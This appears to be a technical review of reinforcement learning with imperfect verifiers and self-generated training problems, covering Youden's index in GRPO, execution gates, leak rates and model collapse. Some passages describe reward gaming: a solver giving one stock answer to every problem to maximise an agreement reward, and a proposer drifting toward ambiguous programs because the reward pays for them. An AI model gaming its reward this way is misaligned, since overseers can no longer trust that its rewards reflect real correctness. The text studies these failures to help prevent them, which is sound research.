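Majority votes and judge models sometimes reward a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or fail to reward a right one (a *false negative*). Researchers have studied the effects of these errors mainly on fixed problem sets, where they can control the error rate.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier's accuracy by *Youden's index*:

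$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR is the share of right answers that the verifier rewards, and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that ignores the answer has $J = 0$. If $J$ is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

The index appears directly in GRPO. Right answers have an average reward of TPR and wrong answers have an average reward of FPR. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation $s$, the average advantage of right answers therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/s$. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer to one problem and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, the simplest version of the theory gives

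$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{s} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive when $p$ is between 0 and 1, so errors become rarer if $J$ is positive and more common if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the error rate has no consistent trend. In this theory, noise with a positive $J$ slows learning but does not change where it ends.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts on individual programs at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

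| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results change direction at zero, as the theory predicts. Every run stopped after two passes through the problems, so the results do not show that noisy training would eventually catch up.

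False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. The equation can account for this early in training, when the model fails most of the time and frequent false positives make the rewards vary more, which increases $s$. At a success rate of 12.8%, $J/s$ is about 0.68 with the false positives in the table and 1.56 with the false negatives. Near the end of training, when the model rarely fails, the equation predicts that false negatives do more harm.

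Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise an 8-billion-parameter model could tolerate on short Python problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of attempts. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so doing it with probability $q$ multiplies the average advantage by $1 - 2q$, which is 0.6 at 20% noise.

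Without noise, the model's average score late in training was 89.0. The score was within 1 point of that at every tested noise rate up to 20%, including 15%, but it was 2 points lower at 30% and much lower from 40% upwards. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues do not propose a general limit on tolerable noise, and they cite Zhu and Kang's 2026 rebuttal of earlier claims that models can learn from incorrect rewards.

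The pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. At 10% noise, inverting the results of whole groups left the model's best score at 89.1, but inverting the results of individual attempts lowered it to 86.4. Independent errors can change which attempts in a group look best, while inverting a whole group only reverses the comparison between its attempts.

Real judges performed less predictably. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1, compared with 90.0 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4, then fell to 65.2 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one was less often right when it predicted a pass. Each result comes from one run.

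These tolerances do not carry over directly to majority votes. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors partly cancelled, whereas a wrong pseudo-label repeats the same error for as long as the system keeps it. In the earlier example, the wrong label rewards none of the right answers and five-sixths of the wrong ones, which gives $J \approx -0.83$ for that question. The theory predicts that the solver will get worse at this question even if most labels in the pool are right. But the theory treats each problem separately, so it cannot predict how learning from correct labels elsewhere would offset the damage.

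Weak test suites also produce persistent errors, since the same bug can pass every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested such errors on three families of models and found that wrong programs did not become more common in any of them. The suites were too lenient, but on average they still separated right programs from wrong ones, so $J$ was positive. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify by static analysis.

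All these experiments used problems that the model did not write. When the model writes its own problems, the errors can also affect which problems it trains on. *Survive or Collapse* found that a reward for agreement can end up highest on ambiguous problems.

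## What happens when invalid problems enter training

A generated problem may have no single right answer, for example because its program crashes or prints something different each time it runs. *Survive or Collapse* reports a controlled study of how training on such problems affects a model. The researchers switched the gate on and off and varied the rewards. They concluded that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable with any of the rewards they tested, and that none of those rewards is enough without the gate. There is strong evidence that invalid problems harm training, but weaker evidence that a strict gate is enough to keep it stable.

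### Seven combinations of gate and reward

Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, acted as both proposer and solver for up to 700 training steps. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the output. The pool started with 32 programs and could hold 16,384. Once it was full, new programs replaced the oldest. Each solver batch mixed recent problems with random ones from the whole pool.

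Three settings changed between runs:

- *The gate.* When it was on, a program had to run without error and give the same output twice. When it was off, every problem that the system could read from the proposer's response entered the pool.
- *The solver's reward.* The grounded reward was 1 for matching Python's output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward was the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so an answer that four attempts had in common earned 0.25.
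- *The proposer's reward.* This was 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight further attempts. A grounded proposer's pass rate came from Python's output. An ungrounded proposer's came from the output that the proposer itself had stated.

Unlike *Absolute Zero*'s formula, this one has no exception for a pass rate of 0, so a problem that the solver never gets right earns the maximum of 1.

Python adds complications, such as outputs that vary between runs and syntax that the model already knows well, so the researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. In this language, `ADD(MUL(x, 2), MAX(x, y))` with x = 3 and y = 5 gives 6 + 5 = 11. For any given x and y, an expression either has exactly one whole-number value or fails, for example by dividing by zero. The gate for this language tries each expression on 25 pairs of small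 numbers and rejects it if it fails on any of them.

The table gives accuracy on held-out problems. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the twin language.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Python | Twin language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
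| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate made far more difference than either reward. Every run with a gate reached at least 0.67 on predicting outputs, and every run without one fell below 0.01. Runs with the gate also improved at finding inputs and writing programs, while runs without it collapsed on both.

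### Agreement on a wrong answer

The two solver rewards failed for different reasons. Suppose a solver with the self-consistency reward makes 16 attempts at a problem. Six give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other six all differ.

| Answer | Attempts | Reward for each | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 6 | 0.375 | +1.09 |
| Right answer | 4 | 0.25 | +0.17 |
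| Other wrong answers | 1 each | 0.0625 | −1.21 |

GRPO strengthens the common wrong answer most. The right answer also gains a little, because its reward is still above average. If training later increases the wrong answer's count to ten attempts while the right one stays at four, the average reward rises to 0.46 and the right answer's advantage becomes negative. Once all 16 attempts agree on the wrong answer, the reward can no longer correct the mistake.

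In both ungated Python runs with this reward, the solver's attempts agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, and almost all of them were wrong.

A solver can go further and give the same answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward for agreement, as Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They saw something close to this in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model they trained with majority votes on 17,398 competition problems. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, it produced nearly random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question.

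Those problems came from people, so agreement on wrong answers does not require invalid problems, though invalid problems probably make it easier. When a program has one output, every attempt that traces it correctly arrives at that output, which gives the right answer an advantage over the many possible mistakes. No answer has that advantage if the program has no definite output, and the solver can settle on any of them. This would explain why the reward for agreement can end up higher on ambiguous programs than on sound ones, which can give bad problems a large influence on training.

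### Programs with no definite output

A grounded reward gives the solver nothing for agreeing on a wrong answer, yet the two ungated Python runs with a grounded solver also collapsed. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimal numbers, or on how it randomises the order of some collections. A program of the last kind might look like this:

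```python
def f(words):
    return "-".join(set(words))
```

For the input ["red", "green", "blue"], the function can return the three words in any of six orders. If all six are equally likely, even a solver that analyzes the function correctly matches the recorded output only one time in six. The reward then strengthens whichever attempts happened to match, although the recorded order could not be determined from the program.

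The proposer receives an average reward of 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83 for this problem, more than for a sound problem that the solver gets right half the time. This reward therefore favours unpredictable programs, whether or not the proposer is grounded.

Results in the twin language, where expressions cannot have ambiguous outputs, support this explanation. The ungated runs with a grounded solver stayed near their starting accuracy, at 0.50 and 0.58. Accuracy still fell to 0.38 and 0.18 in the ungated runs with the self-consistency reward, so ambiguous outputs cannot have caused those two declines.

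A reward that carries no information should stop the solver from improving, but random rewards have no consistent direction, so they don't explain why accuracy in the Python result fell from 0.14 almost to zero. One possible cause is that the proposer and solver are the same model, so training it to write ever stranger programs could damage abilities it needs as a solver. The study did not test this.

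### Why a grounded proposer sped up the collapse

Among the ungated Python runs with the self-consistency reward, the run with a grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps than the run with an ungrounded one. The researchers call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, because giving the proposer accurate information about the solver's mistakes seemed to make training worse.

They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, more precise programs. The solver's attempts can converge on one answer more easily for a clean program than for a confused one, so they all agree sooner, whether or not the answer is right. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards did no harm and accuracy reached 0.67.

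The reward formula suggests another possible cause. A grounded proposer gets the most reward for problems that the solver answers incorrectly. An ungrounded proposer can get just as much by stating a wrong output, because the solver's correct answers then count as failures. The grounded proposer is therefore better at finding problems where the solver's most common answer is wrong, and the self-consistency reward then reinforces that wrong answer. Both explanations fit the result, and the study did not distinguish between them.

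The paradox also rests on little evidence, because it concerns the speed of two runs that both ended near zero. In the twin language, the run with the grounded proposer finished at 0.38, and the run with the ungrounded proposer finished at 0.18.

### Letting some invalid problems through

Real gates make mistakes, so the researchers also tested gates that admitted every valid program and admitted each invalid one with probability $e$, the *leak rate*. A leak rate of 0 is the strict gate, and 1 is no gate. All of these runs used the self-consistency reward and an ungrounded proposer.

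The leak rate is not the share of the pool that is invalid. Suppose the proposer writes $N$ problems and a share $v$ of them is valid. The gate admits all $vN$ valid problems and, on average, $e(1-v)N$ invalid ones. The invalid share of the admitted problems, or contamination, is therefore

$$c = \frac{e(1-v)}{v + e(1-v)}$$

The table works this out for some assumed values of $v$. It is an illustration and does not use measurements from the study.

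| Valid share of proposals | 5% leak | 20% leak | 40% leak | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 16.7% | 28.6% | 50% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 44.4% | 61.5% | 80% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 79.2% | 88.4% | 95% |

If a checker admits 5% of invalid problems and only 5% of the proposals are valid, nearly half of the admitted problems are invalid. The valid share of proposals can also change during a run. If it falls from 80% to 20% while the checker keeps admitting 20% of invalid problems, the invalid share of admitted problems becomes about nine times as large.

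Late in training with the strict gate, the solver's average reward exceeded its true accuracy on the training problems by 0.16. With a 5% leak, that gap increased to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out output prediction barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

If the share of valid problems stays fixed, doubling the leak from 20% to 40% less than doubles the contamination, so the formula alone does not explain such a sharp drop. The researchers attribute the drop to feedback, in which contaminated problems enter the pool and change what the proposer writes, producing more contamination.

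They also tracked a broader validation score, which averages in easier problems and other skills. At a 40% leak, this score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so the model looked unharmed even though it could no longer do the task it was training on. The score ended below its starting value only at a 70% leak, at 0.305 against 0.316. The run with the strict gate reached 0.619 on the same measure, so a comparison with it would have revealed the problem sooner.

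The researchers compare these results with the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which noisy answer-checking on fixed problems reverses learning only when Youden's index falls below zero. Treated as a classifier of programs, the gate has an index of $1 - e$, which is still 0.6 at the 40% leak that ruined training. The researchers conclude that self-generated problems make training less tolerant of noise. That may be true, but the theory's index depends on how often a verifier rewards right and wrong answers, whereas $1 - e$ depends on which programs the gate admits. In these runs, the solver's reward came from agreement, which can favour a wrong answer even on a valid program.

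### The gap between reward and accuracy

The gap is useful because the reward alone can be misleading. If all 16 attempts give the same answer, the average self-consistency reward is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, but the gap is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

Calculating the gap requires true answers. These are easy to get for Python problems, since the system can run the programs even if it doesn't use the outputs as rewards. A system that poses problems in ordinary language would need a labelled sample. Shafayat and colleagues similarly recommend using a small labelled validation set to choose when to stop training.

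Training can be going wrong even when the gap is low. In the earlier example with six, four and six attempts, the average reward is 0.23 and the accuracy is 0.25, so the gap is slightly negative, but GRPO is already strengthening the wrong answer. Negative gaps are common when the solver is uncertain, because its right answers earn less than 1 for agreement. In an average over many problems, they can cancel out the positive gaps from problems where most of the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer.

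A large gap can also be a false alarm. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with majority votes on 32 problems, chosen so that nearly all of the initial votes were wrong. After 100 steps, the model agreed with itself on these problems, but none of its votes matched the true answers. The gap on the training problems must therefore have been large, yet the model's accuracy on two mathematics competitions improved. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model's behaviour only locally. When they trained on 32 problems that were not selected this way, the model's output distribution moved about half as far from the original as it did with 512 problems.

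The gap also may not give much advance warning. In the leak experiment, it rose at a lower leak rate than the one at which held-out accuracy collapsed, but this compares separate runs and doesn't show how early the gap would rise within a single run. In the run that Shafayat and colleagues describe, the reward for agreement jumped at about the same time as accuracy on other tests fell. A rising gap is a good reason to inspect the problems and the solver's answers, but some of the damage may already have happened by then.

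### Opening the gate later

A leak that starts at the first step might do harm only because the model is still weak then. The researchers tested this by training a model with the strict gate for 150 steps and then with a 5% leak. Up to step 400, it did about as well as a model that kept the strict gate. At step 450, its held-out accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict-gate model, and at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686.

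This result fits poorly with the main leak experiment, where a 5% leak from the start left late accuracy at 0.668. Invalid problems could be more harmful when they arrive later, but it is at least as likely that results at a 5% leak vary a lot between runs. The study doesn't report the spread across repeated runs for either result. Together, the two results suggest that a 5% leak is risky, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how much it lowers accuracy.

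The reason for considering a leak at all is that the strict gate's supply of new problems dried up. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. The fully grounded run with a gate went through three phases:

- Up to about step 160, the proposer contributed new problems and the solver improved quickly.
- From then until about step 440, the solver improved more slowly by training again on problems already in the pool.
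- After that, it stopped improving.

Letting up to 20% of invalid problems through the execution check did not increase the share of outputs that entered the pool. The check cannot have been the main obstacle. If it were the only filter, the admitted share would be $v + e(1-v)$, where $v$ is the share of outputs that are valid and $e$ is the leak rate, so a 20% leak would admit at least 20% of the outputs. The researchers attribute the shortage to difficulty, because few of the proposer's problems still suited the solver. They suggest keeping the execution check strict and occasionally adding outside problems.

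Because of this second filter, the contamination formula may also understate the effect of a leak. If the system rejects most valid problems because they have become too easy, while invalid problems still look difficult, the invalid share of the remaining problems will be higher than the formula gives.

### Whether a strict gate is enough

The run with a gate, an ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency reward is the main evidence that a strict gate is sufficient. Neither reward in that run used Python's outputs, and held-out accuracy still rose from 0.14 to 0.67. But the gate ran every program in Python before admitting it to the pool, so it supplied outside information about which programs have a definite output. The result therefore does not show that a model can train stably on its own judgement alone.

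A gate that relies on the model's own judgement can stop working. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly fine-tuned code models on programs that the models had written, using imitation and no reinforcement learning. Some gates applied fixed tests, such as whether a program compiled. Others used the model's own scores. If a model generates program $c$ for task $x$ with probability $p(c \mid x)$ and the gate accepts it with probability $r(x, c)$, the accepted programs follow the distribution

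$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\, r(x, c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\, r(x, c')}$$

If the gate is equally likely to accept anything the model writes, the acceptance probability cancels and $q = p$, so training is the same as with no gate. In the clearest case, the model's approval of its own programs rose while their correctness fell.

Fixed tests kept more of the programs executable and sometimes slowed the decline, but every model that Song and colleagues trained this way still ended below its starting accuracy. Checking that a program compiles does not show that it does the right thing, and imitation has no reward to make up for that.

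Longer experiments also cast doubt on the claim that a strict gate makes any reward safe. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with majority votes as the reward, using about 17,000 human-written mathematics problems that were selected far more carefully than any automatic gate could manage. Accuracy at first matched training with true answers, then collapsed. Even with settings tuned for stability, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In runs of 600 steps, the model collapsed when it trained on 512 or more problems and stayed stable with 128 or fewer.

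The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* lasted at most 700 steps, so they may have ended before a similar decline. The difference could also come from the task. A model that traces a short program may reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which would make agreement among its answers a better sign of correctness than it is in competition mathematics. A longer gated run with the self-consistency reward would help distinguish between these explanations.

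All the runs also started from the same small model, and rewarding agreement affects models differently. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models with majority votes on valid mathematics and science problems. Only the models already trained on a large amount of extra mathematics kept their gains. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science problems at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. A Llama model of the same size improved on mathematics under this reward only after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning. A gate that was sufficient for Qwen3-4B-Base might therefore not be sufficient for another model.

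The other half of the conclusion, that no reward is enough without a gate, holds for the four ungated Python runs, but in the twin language the grounded solvers did not collapse even without a gate. The researchers say the gate was redundant there because the language itself guarantees unambiguous outputs. The scores do not clearly show that the gate helped. With 150 test expressions, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the 0.58 that one ungated run reached is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.60 to 0.63 reached with a gate.

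None of the ungated runs used a proposer reward that penalised invalid programs, as *Absolute Zero*'s does. Such a penalty would discourage the programs that ruined the grounded runs, but it would need the same execution check as the gate. It would also work more slowly, because a gate removes an invalid program before it reaches the solver, while a penalty only makes the proposer less likely to write similar ones later.

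## How the pool of problems changes as it accumulates

Checks determine which problems enter the pool, but what the solver trains on also depends on how long each problem stays there and how often the trainer draws it. Even if every problem is valid and has a correct answer, the mix can drift because the proposer may write more and more problems of one kind.

### What the trainer keeps and discards

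Huang and colleagues' R-Zero keeps no lasting pool, so the solver trains only on questions from the current iteration.

*Absolute Zero* keeps a separate pool for each of its three task types. It stores every valid problem, whatever reward it earned, and has no stated rule for removing any. Before training, the model fills each pool with four batches of problems, or 256 problems at the paper's batch size of 64. The system later draws at random from these pools to fill incomplete batches and to find examples for the proposer's prompt.

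Random draws favour older problems because these were available earlier, when the pool was smaller. Suppose the pool starts with 256 problems from the untrained model, and the proposer adds 64 valid problems at every step. After 100 steps, the original problems make up only about 4% of the pool. But if the system makes the same number of draws at each step, over 500 steps it draws an original problem about seven times as often as one that joined at step 250. The untrained model's problems can therefore keep influencing the proposer after they have become a small part of the pool.

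OPT-Zero, the system for optimisation problems, labels each problem it admits to its pool as hard (one or two correct attempts out of eight), medium (three to six) or easy (seven). The pool holds at most 512 problems, and only a limited number can share the same structure, such as the same number of variables and constraints. When the pool is full, the system removes easy problems first, then medium ones.

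Each round, the solver trains on 64 problems. About 51 (80%) are new, and about 13 (20%) are *replay*, problems that the system admitted earlier. Half of the draws from each source favour hard problems. After training, Jiang and colleagues update the replayed problems' difficulty labels using the solver's latest attempts, which requires no extra attempts.

This refresh reaches only part of the pool. At 13 problems a round, a 15-round run makes fewer than 200 updates, so many problems in a full pool would still have the label they got when they entered. A problem that was hard in round 3 may be easy by round 12 but still be labeled hard, and so outlast problems labeled easier. The removal rule could also retain faulty problems. If a story that omits a constraint gets into the pool, the system will probably label it hard, keep it longer and train on it more often.

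Removing the pool lowered OPT-Zero's average over six test sets from 81.6% to 72.9%, while leaving the proposer untrained lowered it only to 75.1%. Removing the pool took away both the replayed problems and the stored example in the proposer's prompt, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### The training mix as a weighted sum

The distribution of problems that the solver trains on in round $t$ is

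$$D_t = \alpha_t N_t + \beta_t R_t + \gamma_t H, \qquad \alpha_t + \beta_t + \gamma_t = 1$$

where $N_t$ is the distribution of new problems, $R_t$ that of replayed problems and $H$ that of human-written ones. Replay is itself a weighted sum of earlier rounds:

$$R_t = \sum_{s<t} w_{t,s} N_s$$

If the trainer draws at random from a pool that keeps every problem, $w_{t,s}$ is the share of stored problems that came from round $s$. If the pool drops its oldest problems, the weights of early rounds become zero.

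R-Zero has $\alpha = 1$, and OPT-Zero has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. In *Absolute Zero*, the weights depend on how many valid problems the proposer supplies. If a strict gate admits very few new problems, a system that fills the rest of each batch with earlier ones shifts towards replay without anyone choosing to.

Suppose a proposer writes 100 problems per round about two skills, algebra and geometry. The first round is split evenly, and each later round has ten more algebra problems than the one before. The table gives the share of algebra problems in the solver's training data under three policies. *Replacement* uses only the latest round. *Accumulation* draws at random from all rounds so far, including the latest. The policy in the middle column replays problems drawn at random from earlier rounds.

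| Round | Replacement | 80% new, 20% replayed | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% | 65% |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | 70% |

By round 5, geometry makes up 10% of the training problems if new problems replace old ones, and 30% if they accumulate. But if the proposer keeps writing 90% algebra, accumulation only delays the change. Algebra reaches 85% by round 20 and continues to approach 90%. Human problems have a lasting effect because their distribution does not change. If a fifth of each batch came from an evenly split human set and the rest were new problems from the proposer, algebra would stay at 82%.

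The accumulated pool may also be less balanced than it looks in the table, because under GRPO the solver learns nothing from a problem it always gets right. If the solver has mastered everything from the first three rounds, only problems from rounds 4 and 5 affect its weights, and 85% of those are algebra. The old geometry problems become useful again if the solver starts to forget them, since its attempts then give mixed results. Replay is therefore better at preventing forgetting than at teaching more geometry.

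### How old problems shape new ones

The example assumes that the proposer increasingly tends to write algebra problems. In a real system, past problems can influence what the proposer writes next through the model's weights and the proposer's prompt and reward.

When one model both proposes and solves problems, the two roles share weights, so training the solver also changes the proposer. This can improve the proposed problems, as in OPT-Zero, where training only the solver role raised the share of problems whose accompanying code gave the right optimum. It can also do harm. When Huang and colleagues used a single model in R-Zero, its average mathematics score was 47.3 after the first iteration and fell steadily to 43.9 after the fourth. With separate models, the average rose to 49.1 after the third iteration before dropping to 46.5.

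*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured the entropy of a 3-billion-parameter *Absolute Zero* model, which is high when the model spreads probability over many continuations. Entropy fell more slowly when the proposer role received no updates of its own. According to the paper, this is because training both roles doubles the pressure on the same weights. Low entropy may mean a narrower range of problems, but the experiment did not measure that range.

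Stored problems can influence new ones when they are used as examples in the prompt, even if the proposer's weights never change. OPT-Zero, for example, shows the proposer one stored problem and asks for a more challenging model in a surprising setting. Because OPT-Zero removes easy problems first, its examples tend to become harder, so the same request leads to harder problems over time.

The proposer's reward can shift the pool towards neglected topics or away from them. With a difficulty reward, the proposer earns less for familiar algebra problems as the solver gets better at algebra, which could push it back towards geometry. But if the solver fails every geometry problem, the proposer earns nothing for geometry and does better by making its algebra problems harder. In OPT-Zero, past problems affect the reward more directly, because the latest medium-difficulty problems set the size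 targets for new ones.

### What carries over from research on model collapse

Older research studies models trained on text or images that earlier models generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines *model collapse* as a process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set, so that the new models represent reality less accurately. The rare parts of the distribution disappear first. Later, the output varies very little and may bear little resemblance to the original data.

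The main cause is that each generation learns from a finite sample. If 1% of problems are of a rare type, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A model that learns only by imitating that sample cannot recover the missing type. Limits on what the model can represent and imperfections in training add further errors.

Shumailov and colleagues describe each new generation's training data as a weighted sum of new output, the previous generation's data and the original data, much like the formula above. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on text from its earlier generations. Without the original data, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) ended 20 to 28 points higher than the 34 the model had reached with real text. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only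 slightly, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over their data.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short stories. Prediction error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the original ones.

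They also analysed a sequence of linear regression models. If each round of fitting adds a random error, the total after $n$ rounds grows in proportion to one of these sums:

| Training data | Sum | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | $\sum 1 = n$ | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | $\sum 1/i \approx \ln n$ | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | $\sum 1/i^2 < \pi^2/6$ | 1.6 |

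The error stays below a fixed limit only when synthetic data is added to the original data. Using a larger set of purely synthetic data slows the error's growth but doesn't stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in their language models.

Reviews of the later theory differ in emphasis. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data mitigates collapse for many kinds of model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the accumulation result may not extend from linear regression to modern models. It also cites an analysis in which even a small, constant share of synthetic data is harmful in the long run. These findings are compatible, because a model's error can stay below a limit and still be larger than it would be if the model were trained only on real data.

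The accumulation result also depends on the errors being random, so that errors from different rounds partly cancel. But a proposer's reward can push the mix in the same direction every round. Suppose the mix is 50% algebra in round 1, and new problems always contain ten percentage points more algebra than the mix the model has just trained on. With replacement, algebra reaches 90% in round 5. With accumulation, round $t$ raises the pool's share by only $10/t$ points, so algebra reaches 63% in round 5 and 90% in round 83. Accumulation greatly slows a consistent push, but it doesn't limit how far the push can move the mix, because the sum $\sum 1/i$ has no upper limit.

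What accumulation preserves also depends on the data it starts with. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with the original data set, whereas *Absolute Zero* started with problems generated by the untrained model, and those problems may not be worth preserving.

A more basic difference is that the solver learns which of its answers earn a reward, rather than learning to imitate the problems. When a program or proof checker decides the reward, every round adds information that the model's own text does not contain. If geometry problems disappear from the pool, the solver's knowledge of geometry remains, though it may fade as training on algebra changes the weights. Model-collapse theory therefore does not prove that a loop with outside checking must decline. It applies more closely to systems that imitate their own accepted solutions, as *Propose, Solve, Verify* does.

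### What verification can and cannot prevent

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked whether checking synthetic answers prevents collapse. They first trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. The model's top-ranked answer out of 50 candidates was accurate to within 1% for 19.2% of the matrices, but at least one of the 50 was that accurate for 60.4%. The model often produced a good answer but didn't rank it first, so an outside check could select better answers.

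Their theory concerns a simple classifier with unlimited training data. If a share $p$ of the synthetic labels is wrong, and a verifier keeps a right label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$, training succeeds when

$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

This is the same as requiring right labels to outnumber wrong ones after checking. If a verifier keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, the requirement is met as long as fewer than 75% of the labels are wrong before checking. Above 75%, the classifier learns to predict the opposite of the correct label.

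*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studied repeated training on filtered data, again with linear regression. Filtering can improve the model in the short term, depending on the amount of synthetic data and on how biased and strict the verifier is.

Feng and colleagues' result supports checking answers, but they obtained it with a fixed distribution of questions. In the two-skill example, algebra could still rise to 90% of the mix even if every problem were valid and every answer correct. Stopping this kind of drift requires some control over which questions enter the mix.

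Huang and colleagues suggest that a form of model collapse contributes to R-Zero's eventual decline, because wrong labels alone do not explain its timing. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% of its labels were right.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tried to measure how much each round of such a loop adds. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from round $t-1$, then compare how badly it predicts the text of the two rounds. The difference is the *learnable information gain*. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain equals

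$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$ and $H$ is its entropy. In a 15-round R-Zero run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

The mix can still be changing when the gain is zero. If the two skills were the only thing that varied, a shift from 50% to 60% algebra would give a gain of exactly zero, because the change in distribution and the loss of entropy cancel. A shift from 60% to 70% would give about −0.04. The measure also compares each round only with the previous one, so problems that return after a gap can look new.

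### Human data as an anchor

*Anchor data* are human-written problems or documents that keep generated problems close to a chosen distribution. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added them to R-Zero's design. Their system, R-Few, samples 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, and uses the sample in two ways:

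- The proposer's prompt contains between zero and five human examples, chosen at random. With zero examples, the proposer works as it does in R-Zero.
- The solver trains on human questions along with generated ones. The system keeps questions of medium difficulty from both sources and gives the human ones extra weight.

The paper also describes a reward for generated questions that resemble the human ones, but neither its reward formula nor its algorithm includes this reward. The table gives average scores on five mathematics and four general reasoning tests. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

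| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Even with 1% of the human data, R-Few averaged 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than R-Zero. The larger R-Few model also beat General-Reasoner by 0.7 points on average, but this lead depends on one mathematics test, AMC, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner scored 64.8. On the other eight tests, General-Reasoner averaged 0.1 points higher.

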